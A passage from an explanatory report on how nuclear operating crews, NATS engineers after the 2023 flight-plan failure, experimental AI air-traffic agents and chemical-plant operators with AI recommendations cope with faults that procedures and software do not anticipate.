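In one emergency, reactor coolant leaked into a low-pressure system that removes leftover heat after a shutdown. The system's relief valve empties into a tank inside the containment. As the pressure rose, the valve opened and the tank burst. This set off radiation alarms inside the containment, as an ordinary leak there would have, but the main damage was elsewhere. At one plant a pipe broke in the auxiliary building, and at the other a heat exchanger broke and let reactor coolant into the plant's cooling water. In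 the heat-exchanger version, the researchers suppressed the most direct alarm and delayed the radiation in the auxiliary building until most crews had passed the step that checks for it. A procedure for this type of leak existed, but eight of the nine crews could not reach it by following the steps.

In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor. The procedure required the crew to open and then close a relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The valve then showed as closed but kept leaking, and the procedure did not cover the leak. The pressure and water level in the pressurizer fell, but the crew expected this anyway because its efforts to restore feedwater were cooling the plant.

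| Emergency | Crews | Hidden fault | Crews that identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leak with a broken pipe | 11 | A single leak behind all the alarms | 8 |
| Coolant leak with a broken heat exchanger | 9 | The broken heat exchanger | 5, one of them told by the instructor |
| Feedwater lost for good | 8 | The leaking relief valve | 5 |
| Feedwater lost, then restored | 7 | The leaking relief valve | 5 |

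(Three more crews ran the last version, but they had closed a backup valve early on, so they never had a leak to find.)

Roth and colleagues reported that about 10% of crews had difficulty, roughly one per scenario. But the table shows that crews found the hidden fault in only 23 of 35 runs, or about two-thirds. Part of the gap arises because the 10% figure counts partial success as success. For example, all nine crews in the heat-exchanger version found the leak into the low-pressure system, but four of them did not trace the contaminated cooling water to the heat exchanger.

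In the heat-exchanger version, five of the nine crews noticed that the reactor was losing water fast, but that pressure and humidity in the containment were lower than such a leak should cause. They concluded that this was not the ordinary leak it appeared to be before they had any positive sign of trouble elsewhere.

### Crew J

In the broken-pipe version, Crew J missed a high-pressure alarm from the low-pressure system just before the reactor shut down at 11:12. By 11:15 an operator had noticed that the relief tank was hot and suspected a leak into it. The supervising operator, who reads out the procedure and directs the others, wanted to finish the immediate steps first. At 11:21 radiation alarms were sounding in both the containment and the auxiliary building, and he told everyone to keep both facts in mind. Because of the radiation in the containment, the crew moved to E-1 at 11:28.

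At 11:40 they reached a step that required them to identify and isolate the leakage, with no guidance on how to do it. The supervising operator called a conference, and the crew spread out piping diagrams and looked for anything that could drain into the tank. They dismissed the low-pressure system because the valves between it and the reactor should have been closed and without power. An operator suggested the seals of the main coolant pumps instead. This was easy to test, since closing the seals' drain valves should then stop the fall in reactor pressure within seconds. After checking that this would do no harm, they closed the valves, but the pressure kept falling.

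The supervising operator then asked why they had ruled out the low-pressure system. At 11:51 the technical advisor went through the printed alarm log and found the alarm they had missed some 40 minutes earlier. Within about two minutes the crew had a new explanation, which was that water was leaking backward through a series of one-way valves into the low-pressure system, then out through its relief valve into the tank. Closing one more valve would test this but would also disable part of the emergency cooling. The crew would lose nothing for the moment, because the reactor's pressure was still too high for the affected pumps to deliver any water. At 11:56 the shift supervisor went to get approval from the manager on call, and the exercise ended three minutes later.

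This is reframing, because the backward leak had not been on the crew's list. The written step was only an instruction to find the leak. The crew decided on their own to use the diagrams and the alarm log and to test the pump seals.

The explanation may have been wrong. Roth and colleagues had intended the leak to come through the two closed valves that Crew J dismissed. But the training instructors thought a backward leak was just as plausible, and no evidence distinguished the two explanations, so the researchers accepted either. Seven of the 11 crews considered the closed valves, and only two had someone check them.

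Crew J took about 40 minutes to reach a diagnosis, but the pipe in the auxiliary building broke about five minutes into the event. An earlier diagnosis might have let the crew isolate the leak before the pipe broke. Four of the five crews that noticed the first alarm diagnosed a problem in the low-pressure system early. Of the six that missed it, four recognized the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker in the auxiliary building, phoned in a report. Crew L had the same sparse clues as Crew J and never found the leak. It decided there were two separate leaks, which explained the alarms but not the burst tank.

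Having several people in the room helped. In the broken-pipe version, three crews abandoned an implausible first explanation for a better one, and each time the better one came from someone who had not proposed the first. But this only works if people tell each other what they notice. In the heat-exchanger version, one crew's shift supervisor saw that the tank had burst but never told the supervising operator, and that crew was late to find the leak.

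### Steps that didn't fit the plant

At one point in E-1, crews had to check whether the pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing", in order to detect a broken steam generator. In six of the broken-pipe runs, the pressure was falling, but only because the crew was cooling the plant. A literal answer would have sent them back to the first step. In five of these runs, the crew called the pressure stable and moved on, as their training allowed.

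Another crew went back and forth between E-1 and a procedure for stopping emergency pumps. Stopping the pumps made the pressure fall, which returned the crew to E-1, and restarting them made it rise, which met the condition for stopping them again. This loop could have continued indefinitely. The technical advisor noticed it and worked out that leaving the pumps off this time would get the crew past the step that kept sending them back. An expert on the procedures later suggested that leaving the pumps running would have been better, but that also meant departing from the literal text.

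When crews got feedwater back, they returned to the procedure they had been using before the loss. One of its steps was to close the valves the feedwater was now flowing through. All eight crews that got this far refused to close them. The procedure writers had foreseen the problem, and their background documents left it to the operators' judgment.

Crews also caught their own mistakes by monitoring the steps. Three crews missed a transfer to another procedure, and all three noticed two steps later, when they reached an action that made no sense in their situation.

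### Adherence and its limits

It is natural to object that people who feel free to skip steps will sometimes skip the wrong ones, and that a crew under stress is safer following instructions that engineers worked out calmly in advance. The study contains good evidence for this. After recovering feedwater, seven crews came to a step that required them to start *safety injection*, which pumps emergency water into the reactor, because the pressure was low. All seven declined, mostly because they attributed the low pressure to their own cooling of the plant. Five were right. The other two still had the leaking relief valve, and for them the written step was correct. (These two were not a random pair, since crews that had found the leak had already stopped it.)

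Roth and colleagues also concede that crews that followed the procedures by rote would eventually have prevented severe core damage, which is what the procedures are meant to guarantee, even if they don't handle each fault in the best way. But conditions would have become much worse first. In the coolant leak, the plant would have lost a large amount of reactor water. Where feedwater never returned, the level in the reactor vessel would have dropped below 40% before the procedures addressed the problem. This would have used up most of the margin for further failures.

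A second way to address the crews' difficulties is to write better procedures. This works for some gaps. For example, later guidelines added a transfer from E-1 to the procedure for the disguised leak. It works less well for timing problems, because the procedure writers would have to foresee every order in which the symptoms might appear.

Following procedures too strictly also did harm. In the case where feedwater never returned, a written caution allowed crews to start safety injection if conditions "degrade". Six of the eight crews said afterwards they had thought they could not act until the plant met an explicit criterion, although the caution contained none. Waiting was not obviously wrong, because starting safety injection might have delayed the return of feedwater. However, most crews just looked for a rule, and few weighed the risk of starting injection against the risk of waiting.

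The better crews kept following the procedure while checking whether it was bringing the plant to the required state, which is closer to monitoring than to improvising. In the coolant-leak runs, some crews split up, with one group looking for the leak while the other worked through the steps. These crews reached the procedure for cooling down the plant after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two jobs. The comparison covers only 16 crews, and they chose their own way of working, so the crews that split up may simply have been better. Splitting up also requires good communication, because one group can shut down equipment that the other needs.

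Crews were cautious about actions outside the procedure. Before closing a valve, they asked whether the plant needed that system now and whether they could reopen it later. One crew declined to start safety injection but agreed to start it if they could not hold the water level.

The written criteria also remained useful as a check on the crew. One of the two crews that wrongly declined safety injection believed for a long time that there was no leak, but started the injection later, when the reactor water came too close to boiling and met a criterion on the foldout page. As with software, a disagreement between the procedure's situational model and the crew's is a reason to look again. Crews miss that warning if they follow the procedure strictly or if they skip a step without asking why it is there. The study can't show which policy is safer overall, because it had no comparison crews that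 were required to follow the steps by rote. But it shows that crews need to keep checking the procedure against the plant, since following it literally could mean cutting off the feedwater they had just restored.

### Software that diagnoses for the crew

An early AI program called the Cognitive Environment Simulation had already diagnosed the disguised coolant leak. David Woods, Emilie Roth and Harry Pople developed it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to model how operators think. Roth and colleagues recount that in a small earlier study, it detected disturbances sooner than human crews and traced their implications more thoroughly. But the crews were pairs of training instructors, one pair per event, who also had to carry out procedures. The program did not have to carry out procedures or convince a crew that it was right. Its developers tried to teach it to work with the procedures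 but ran out of time.

The main argument for such help is that it gives crews more time. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, who built a support system for operators, observe that how quickly a crew diagnoses an upset sometimes limits how well it can manage it. *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* gives the example of a small leak in the cooling system, which may go unnoticed until it reaches a critical threshold. If software detected the early signs, the crew would have ample time to correct the fault.

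*A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures* (Hsieh, 2010), from Taiwan, described software that combines unusual symptoms and suggests the procedure that fits them best. A related paper, *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures*, compared the operators' original way of diagnosing faults with one that included an expert system. The system made diagnosis easier and reduced errors by quickly suggesting likely procedures. An expert system applies rules that people wrote in advance, so it is closer to an automatic system than to an AI component. This one also helps operators choose from a list of existing procedures. Counting errors in such a task requires a correct procedure for every fault, so the result applies to faults that have one. It does not show what operators would do if the right answer was not on the list and the software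 suggested the nearest match.

Two recent simulator experiments come close to addressing this question, although neither tested a diagnosis aid. *AutoGraph* (2025) presents software that carries out written procedures on a digital control room's screens. In its experiment, six graduate students performed five tasks under time pressure on a full-scope simulator of a two-reactor plant. The software executes existing procedures, so it was not built for states that have no suitable procedure. The experiment also does not establish whether such software would detect that it was going round in a loop or that its next step would cut off the feedwater, both of which the people reading the steps noticed in 1994.

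*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) uses software to estimate operators' situation awareness. Researchers recorded the eye movements, skin electrical activity and questionnaire answers of 41 participants as they handled a small rupture of a steam generator tube. Of the participants, 33 were licensed operators, which makes the group far more realistic than one made up of students. But the tube rupture was the only scenario, and it is a standard accident with its own procedure. For a known accident, researchers can say which instruments a well-informed operator should be watching. That may be harder for an unfamiliar one. In the disguised coolant leak, Crew J's most useful piece of evidence was in a printed log.

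These experiments therefore don't show what happens when an aid and its crew meet a fault outside the aid's categories. The software might report that nothing fits, or it might name the closest fault in its categories with high confidence, as the classifiers described earlier can. A partly correct answer could be just as harmful. An aid that announced a loss of feedwater in the 1994 scenario would have been right, but it would have given the crew another reason to blame the falling pressure on their own cooling and miss the leaking valve. Operators have worked with AI recommendations in a simulated chemical plant, but those results may not hold for crews of four or five who are also working through a decision tree.

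The missing test could use Roth and colleagues' scenarios with little change. Researchers would withhold the leaking valve from the aid's rules or training data, run licensed crews with and without the aid, and count how many close the backup valve before the relief tank bursts. At least one crew without any aid closed it in time, about five minutes after its operator first saw the pressurizer level rise sharply.

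## British air traffic control: the 2023 flight-plan failure and the testing of AI controllers

In the nuclear simulator, Crew J lost time because it believed that two valves were closed and so ruled out the right part of the plant. On 28 August 2023, engineers at NATS, the company that controls aircraft flying over the UK, similarly ruled out the right explanation for a computer failure because they believed that one program had stopped sending data to another. They needed more than four hours and the manufacturer's help to discover that this was wrong, and by then NATS had cut air traffic to a small fraction of normal. The software that failed was automated but used no AI. NATS is also testing software that controls simulated aircraft by itself, which no software yet does in real operations.

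Both NATS and an independent panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British aviation regulator, investigated the 2023 failure. The panel's findings are in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The CAA published both final reports in November 2024.

### One flight plan

Before flying through controlled airspace, an airline must file a flight plan that gives the aircraft's type, speed and route. In Europe the plan goes to Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental body that manages traffic flows. Eurocontrol adds more *waypoints*, the named positions that mark a route, and forwards the plan to the countries that need it. At NATS's control center in Swanwick, in southern England, a program called FPRSA-R extracts the British part of the route and passes it on for display on the controllers' screens.

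At 08:32 that morning, FPRSA-R received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It contained two versions of the route, the one the airline had filed and Eurocontrol's longer list of waypoints. The program found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace in both. It then looked in the filed route for the exit point on the longer list, SITET, which was missing because the airline had named only the airway for that stretch, as the rules allow. The next waypoint on the longer list, ETRAT, was missing too, so the program tried the one after it, DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The filed route included a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.

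FPRSA-R now had a flight that appeared to leave the UK before it arrived. It raised a critical exception, a last resort for errors that the software can't handle, and switched to maintenance mode to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup machine took over, received the same plan and did the same. All of this took less than 20 seconds.

The panel estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another waypoint. International standards keep such pairs far apart, which prevents people from confusing them, but the program still did because it matched only the letters. As in Ohio, ordinary conditions had combined into an unexpected state. NATS lists six that had to coincide to cause the failure, and the program had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without stopping in this way.

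NATS had partly foreseen the problem. Its design documents covered duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left the necessary logic out of the code. The 2018 version contained another check, which would have detected that the result was nonsense, sent the plan to a person and continued processing the others. That check was lost in 2021, when Comsoft rewrote that part of the program to accommodate a change in the airspace. NATS tested the new version on more than 400,000 plans, but none met all six conditions. NATS learned of the lost check only in June 2024, when one of its engineers ran the Los Angeles plan through the old software.

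### Why the backup failed too

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a single cause disables both a machine and its backup. NATS had put its two machines in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, but both ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

Suppose two identical machines each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, both machines will fail on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. But if one failure in ten has a cause that stops both, they will fail together about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. Adding a third identical machine would hardly change this figure, because the shared cause would stop it too. FirstEnergy's standby server had the same weakness in 2003, when it took over the stalled alarm program along with everything else.

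One remedy is to run different software on the backup. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and the radio link to aircraft, but told the panel that it would cost too much for flight plans. Neither NATS nor Comsoft knew of any other air traffic service that did it. A cheaper remedy is to avoid giving the backup the input that has just stopped the main machine. Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving the same input. Both companies pointed out that the backup was mainly there for hardware faults, but this left NATS with no backup for a software fault.

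### Four hours of stored data

The failure did not immediately affect the controllers, because the system behind their screens always stored flight data for the next four hours. The table shows what happened during those four hours and afterwards.

| Time | The search for the fault | Air traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both machines stop | Staff start to enter flight data by hand |
| 08:59 | On-site engineers try to restart the software | |
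| 09:06 | They phone a specialist, who is on call at home | |
| 10:12 | The specialist agrees to come in | |
| 11:00 | | A limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives and, from 11:53, tries restarting the hardware | NATS holds its first conference call with airlines |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts its own design expert | |
| 12:30 | | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour; the stored data run out two minutes later |
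| 12:39 | The design expert calls the manufacturer | |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer has the faulty message isolated | |
| 13:00 | | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | |
| 15:24 | | NATS starts to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | | The last limits end |

FPRSA-R processed 700 to 800 plans in a typical busy hour, whereas staff could process about 60 by hand. They had seven terminals for entering data, but all the incoming plans arrived at a separate terminal with one printer, in a format that staff had to translate. Meanwhile, the stored data were becoming outdated because flights change their routes, heights and times, so staff gave priority to correcting the data on aircraft already in the air.

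NATS had four hours of stored data, but it had to limit departures well before that ran out, because a limit can't hold back aircraft that have already taken off and doesn't apply to departures from outside Europe and its neighboring regions. When the CAA's panel asked whether storing more data would help, NATS replied that after about two hours there would be more corrections than people could enter by hand, however much data it had stored. Replacing 80% of the program's capacity with people would take about 200 extra staff and cost £10.75 million a year. The panel accepted that this was not worthwhile.

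Not everyone at NATS understood how little time was left, and this was the weakest part of the incident teams' shared understanding of the situation. According to NATS, some staff thought the company would need to limit flights only near the end of the four hours, while those in the operations room were planning to do so much earlier. The teams managing the incident had a shared log for keeping one another informed, but they used it inconsistently.

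### Why the fault took so long to find

The engineers received alerts at once, whereas the Ohio alarm processor had failed silently. But the log entry recorded only that the program had gone into maintenance mode and did not identify the flight plan responsible.

Flight plans reached FPRSA-R through a message switch, which held them in a "pending" queue until FPRSA-R acknowledged them. After the failure, staff followed the procedure and set up a second, "pause" queue to hold back new messages. They believed that the switch was now sending nothing to FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan as the cause and looked for more complicated faults inside the program. But the Los Angeles plan was still at the front of the pending queue. FPRSA-R stopped before it could acknowledge the plan, so the switch delivered it again each time the engineers restored the connection.

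The two machines stopped within 20 seconds of each other, and stopped again after every restart, so the failures probably had a common cause. The input was an obvious candidate, but the engineers had ruled it out. Each failed restart could then only make a deep fault in the program seem more likely to them. Inspecting the pending queue would have tested their assumption, but NATS had no clear documentation of how its systems were connected.

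The way NATS organized the search also slowed it. NATS has four levels of engineering support: on-site generalists, system specialists, design experts and the manufacturer. It called them in one after another and didn't contact the design expert while the specialist spent about an hour and a half driving to Swanwick. The specialist was at home because it was a public holiday, and NATS scheduled its engineers according to planned maintenance, not air traffic. People on the incident calls suggested asking for more help sooner, but the team was absorbed in trying to solve the problem, and no single person was in charge of the whole response.

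NATS calculates that if the specialist had not had to drive in, and everything else had happened at the same pace, it would have had a likely solution by 11:23, still too late to avoid the first limits on flights. Restoring the system took another hour and a half on the day, so it might have been running again just before 13:00. Calling the manufacturer in the first hour could have saved much more time.

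Comsoft, which had built both the switch and FPRSA-R, found a workaround within 20 to 30 minutes. Its engineers did not yet understand why the plan stopped the program, but they saw in the detailed logs that one message kept arriving. They had the operator of the switch move the pending messages into a separate queue, which got the system running again. Comsoft told the panel that NATS's engineers could not reasonably have found the cause alone, and that their earlier work had helped Comsoft rule out other possibilities.

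### Was it right to stop?

UK airspace handled 5,592 flights that day, compared with a forecast of 7,536. The CAA estimates that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of more than three hours another 95,000, and shorter delays at least 300,000 more. Some passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend, and some had packed their medicine in suitcases they could no longer reach. The panel puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

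Flights remained disrupted after the software was repaired. Airlines had canceled flights without knowing when the traffic limits would end, and several smaller airports and airlines first heard of the problem from the news. When NATS lifted the limits, demand at first filled the available capacity, but the evening was then much quieter than usual. At 20:30, NATS expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, compared with about 20 normally.

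NATS defends designing the program to stop when it encounters an error it can't handle. Controllers use flight plans to identify aircraft and predict conflicts between them, so a wrong route could be dangerous. The program could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. Skipping a plan is also risky, because later messages amend earlier ones and make no sense without them. NATS found no safety incidents that day resulting from the failure.

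The panel still concluded that the program should have set the plan aside and continued, and it has the better argument. The 2018 version could do that with this plan. Staff at Swanwick already routinely corrected the few plans that the software rejected, and they would have had four hours to deal with this one before the aircraft arrived. NATS's concern about a wider fault is reasonable, but the program could set aside one bad plan and stop only if several more quickly followed.

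Stopping protected controllers from one corrupt route, but it left them facing the prospect of many aircraft with missing or outdated information, a version of the danger it was meant to prevent. People kept the situation safe by working around the missing data. Data staff entered the most urgent changes, and flow managers reduced traffic to a level the remaining data could support, while finding 365 flights they could safely exempt from the limits. The disruption fell mostly on airlines and their passengers. NATS acknowledges that protecting aircraft in the air moved some of the risk to crowded terminals, which its incident procedures did not take into account.

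NATS corrected this fault within three weeks. After learning about the lost check, the CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure the program also keeps running when it encounters errors that nobody has specified. That repair is more important, because the next flight plan the program cannot process will probably expose a different fault.

### A training course for machines

The controllers worked without AI in 2023. NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, are studying whether software could take over some of the controllers' decisions. They have built a *digital twin* of UK en route airspace, a simulation that draws on data from the real airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

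The twin covers the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre and uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A user chooses one or more sectors for an agent (the software under test) to control. In the other sectors, the twin replays real traffic. When an aircraft enters a chosen sector, the twin generates its path from then on with a model that combines the physics of flight with patterns learned from past flights. The same aircraft may climb quickly in one run and slowly in the next, just as real climb rates vary. The agent can see the forecast wind but not the wind that actually moves the aircraft.

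Carvell, Thomas and colleagues assessed the agents using an adapted version of NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers (*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026). The course follows the CAA's legal requirements and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The researchers recreated these exercises in the twin for the agents to practice on and kept the examination exercises hidden.

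Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute examination runs. An instructor watched each run, graded it on a four-point scale and explained the grades in writing. A certified assessor then used these reports to decide whether the agent was satisfactory in each area. The researchers left out two of the six areas the course normally covers. They dropped communication because the agents sent instructions through a software interface rather than by radio, and they left human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake, to future work.

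To test whether instructors agree on what good control looks like, the team had at least seven of them grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.64. This is well above chance but far from unanimous, so one instructor's grade on one run is only a rough guide. The instructors agreed as much about the agents as about the trainees.

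Neither agent learned its behavior from data. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, so it counts as an automatic system in this report, although the researchers call it an AI agent. Falcon, an AI component, searches for good flight paths with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the planned routes and heights and keeps the better versions.

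| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A candidate must be satisfactory in every area, so neither agent passed. Hawk improved a great deal between January and August. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which its aircraft had not reached the height agreed with the next sector. One missed by so much that it involved two other sectors, and Hawk did not try to make it circle while it changed height. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed height, and Hawk detected conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. But the team appears to have used the same three exercises both times, and the developers had detailed comments from the first round, so some of the improvement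 may not carry over to other traffic.

### Separation that survives a surprise

Both agents kept their aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as the course requires. They still failed on safety because they did not *ensure* this separation. To ensure it, a controller must give instructions that will keep the aircraft apart without further instructions, whatever the wind does and however slowly the pilots react.

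For example, suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the height of another that will cross its path. A careful controller first clears it to climb to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, and allows the rest of the climb after the two have passed. If her radio fails before then, the aircraft are still safe. A controller who predicts that the first aircraft will be well above the second when they cross could approve the whole climb at once. She would usually be right, but if the aircraft climbed slowly, the two could cross at the same height.

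The assessor found several situations where Falcon had not ensured safety. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. A single perceived safety error can severely lower a candidate's grade, so these results don't mean that the agents were often close to an accident. But ensuring separation leaves a margin for events that nobody has predicted, so the agents were weakest in the skill that matters most in an unexpected state.

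Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit heights a fixed condition of the search. Without such a constraint, it tends to choose highly optimized paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques that the course teaches, so a controller who had to take over from it might need longer to understand its plan.

### The surprises that the course leaves out

The researchers' list of what the agents must handle includes aircraft that catch up with one another, cross paths or meet head-on. An agent must also correct its own errors and react when a situation could become unsafe. If an aircraft can't reach its agreed height, the agent should revise the agreement with the next sector, but the course is designed so that every agreed height is achievable. The list has no emergencies, radio failures or missing flight plans. It also excludes the handling of aircraft without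 a working transponder (the device that reports an aircraft's identity and height), and the twin shows these aircraft as if they had one. The exercises are confidential, so some may contain surprises that aren't on the list.

Starting with routine traffic is reasonable, since human trainees do so too. Pepper and colleagues write that a full safety evaluation would also include rare events, such as radio failures and aircraft straying into controlled airspace, but they leave these to future work. The twin can already simulate a pilot who misunderstands an instruction. NATS could also draw harder tests from the training its working controllers receive for unusual circumstances and emergencies. After the 2023 failure, NATS began to create exercises of this kind about the loss of major systems.

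Carvell and colleagues do not describe any run in which a controller and an agent shared traffic, whether or not anything unexpected happened. The instructors only observed and graded. But the twin allows a person to control the sector next to an agent's, so such a study would be possible.

### Levels of teaming

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has considered in more detail what sharing should involve. Its rules no longer bind the UK, which left the agency's system at the end of 2020. The agency's concept paper on machine learning, in the edition of March 2024, divides AI applications into these levels:

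| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person to perceive or analyze the situation |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide what to do |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work, to help a person reach his or her own goal |
| 2B, collaboration | Works with a person toward a shared goal, and both can change the plan and the division of work as they go |
| 3A | Decides and acts while a person keeps a limited ability to override it |
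| 3B | Decides and acts without any human override |

The agency considers shared situation awareness necessary for collaboration but not for cooperation, because in cooperation the division of work is fixed in advance. A collaborating system should form its own representation of the situation, support the person's awareness and help maintain shared awareness. In complex abnormal situations, it should identify the problem and tell the person the cause, the proposed solution and the likely consequences. A message naming the faulty plan would have spared NATS's engineers most of their search, although FPRSA-R was not AI and never had to meet such a standard.

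The levels describe how people would use a product, so Hawk and Falcon have no level of their own. An agent that only suggested instructions to a controller would be at level 1B. But in the tests, the agents controlled the traffic alone, which is closest to level 3. The grades therefore provide little evidence about cooperation or collaboration.

A test of collaboration could recreate the situation that NATS feared in 2023. An agent would control a busy sector. When the flight plans for several approaching aircraft failed to arrive, it would have to notice and hand over to a human controller. If the agent had ensured separation, she could concentrate on identifying the new arrivals. Otherwise, she would first have to find the pairs of aircraft that were safe only as long as the agent kept giving instructions.

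## A simulated chemical plant: operators with and without AI recommendations

In a simulated chemical plant, researchers had an AI recommend what to do and a person carry it out. They expected the AI to be particularly useful when alarms arrive faster than a person can deal with them, as happened for nearly twelve hours before a fatal fire at an Ohio refinery in 2022.

### The Toledo refinery fire

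On 20 September 2022, two brothers died in a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) that the automatic alarm system produced 3,712 alarms at one console in the twelve hours before the fire. The console averaged 254 alarms an hour that day, up from about nine an hour the day before. Engineers consider about ten alarms in ten minutes the most that one person can handle, and call anything above that an *alarm flood*.

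A leak that morning had shut down part of the refinery. At 17:41, a control-room operator opened a valve to lower the level in one vessel. This sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, into a tower that was running on vapor only, and the tower overflowed into a drum that normally holds fuel gas. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 18:10, but nobody in the control room radioed the workers outside until 18:17. In those minutes the console produced 55 alarms.

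The workers tried to drain the drum, but naphtha was flowing in almost twice as fast as the closed drain line could remove it. Several staff believed the liquid was a solution of water and amines, and technicians had calibrated one of the level gauges for that solution. Naphtha is lighter, so the gauge stopped at about 67% while the drum was overflowing. The two brothers, who may also have thought the liquid was the amine solution, released it onto the ground, and its vapor ignited at 18:46.

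The CSB concluded that without the alarm flood, the operators might have traced the naphtha to the valve and closed it. The refinery's new owner has since revised its alarm policy and now reviews every time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to the CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 21*. This is better than judging alarms by monthly averages, because a common industry target allows floods 1% of the time, or about seven hours a month, and those hours could all fall in one person's shift.

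### Three faults in a formaldehyde plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested AI advice on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Their volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, who each worked alone. A group of 23 had procedures on a screen. They clicked on an alarm to see the steps for finding the cause, correcting it and checking the result. A second group of 25 had the same screens and a suggestion box from the AI. (The researchers give the total as 47, although the groups add up to 48.)

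The box showed the likely cause, sometimes before any alarm sounded. It listed only the steps the situation required and often gave an exact setting for a control. The participants still had to carry out every step themselves.

Two of the faults affected the methanol tank. As the pump empties the tank, nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure. If there is too little nitrogen, air can get in and form a flammable mixture, or the tank can collapse. The third fault affected the reactor's cooling. Each run lasted 15 to 18 minutes.

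| Fault | What the operator had to do | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| The automatic control of the tank pressure fails | Set the nitrogen flow by hand | No |
| The main nitrogen supply fails | Switch to the backup, which starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime | No |
| A cooling-water control fails | Call the supervisor, who sends someone to repair it, and keep the reactor from overheating until then | Yes |

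The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate six factors, including mental demand, effort and frustration. A smartwatch recorded pulse, skin temperature and the skin's electrical activity, and special glasses tracked eye movements.

The researchers measured situation awareness with two methods that can disagree. During each run, participants answered questions about what they were monitoring, planning and doing, a method called SPAM. After the run, they filled in SART, a questionnaire on which they rated, for example, how unstable the situation was and how much mental capacity they had to spare. Performance measures, such as the time to the first action, the time to clear the alarm and the final state of the plant, came from the simulator's logs.

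### How the AI arrived at its advice

The AI had two parts, one based on probabilistic inference and the other on learning. The first was an *influence diagram*, a network of probabilities that also includes the available actions and how bad each outcome would be. The researchers built it from the plant's physical equations and expert knowledge.

The diagram first checked for contradictions. In automatic mode, for example, the nitrogen flow should be about 4 cubic meters an hour. If the reading was much lower, the diagram tested whether a failure of the automatic control would explain it. When the main nitrogen supply failed, the diagram at first attributed the problem to the automatic control too. Ten seconds later the contradiction remained, so it attributed the problem to the supply and recommended the backup.

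The diagram then chose the action with the highest *expected utility*, looking up to ten minutes ahead. For an action a, possible faults h and evidence e, the formula is

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e).

U(a, h) is the value of the result if the operator takes action a and the fault is h. The program multiplies it by the probability of that fault given the evidence, and adds up the products for all the faults on its list. Here is an example with invented numbers:

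| | Fault A, probability 0.7 | Fault B, probability 0.3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 80 | 20 | 62 |
| Action 2 | 40 | 90 | 55 |

The program recommends action 1, because 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. It would switch to action 2 if the probability of fault A fell below about 0.64, so a small change in the evidence can reverse the advice. In the experiment, a button in the suggestion box blinked whenever the advice changed.

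The diagram could only recommend a range for a setting, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic meters an hour. The second part of the AI chose an exact value using several *reinforcement-learning agents*, neural networks that learn by trial and error. In training, each agent received a penalty that grew as the plant's readings moved further from their targets. Each agent specialized in one kind of fault, and the diagram's diagnosis determined which one ran. For the first fault, the agent recommended 5.6 cubic meters an hour.

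Neural networks can produce erratic values, so the program showed the agent's value only if it lay within the diagram's range. Otherwise the participant saw only the range. This is a sensible safeguard against a bad number, but it can't catch a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis determines which agent and which range the program uses. NATS's backup machine had a similar weakness, because one bad flight plan could stop both it and the main machine.

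### A fault that is not in the table

Suppose the real cause is a third fault, C, which nobody included in the diagram. The right response is action 3, which is mediocre for faults A and B but excellent for C.

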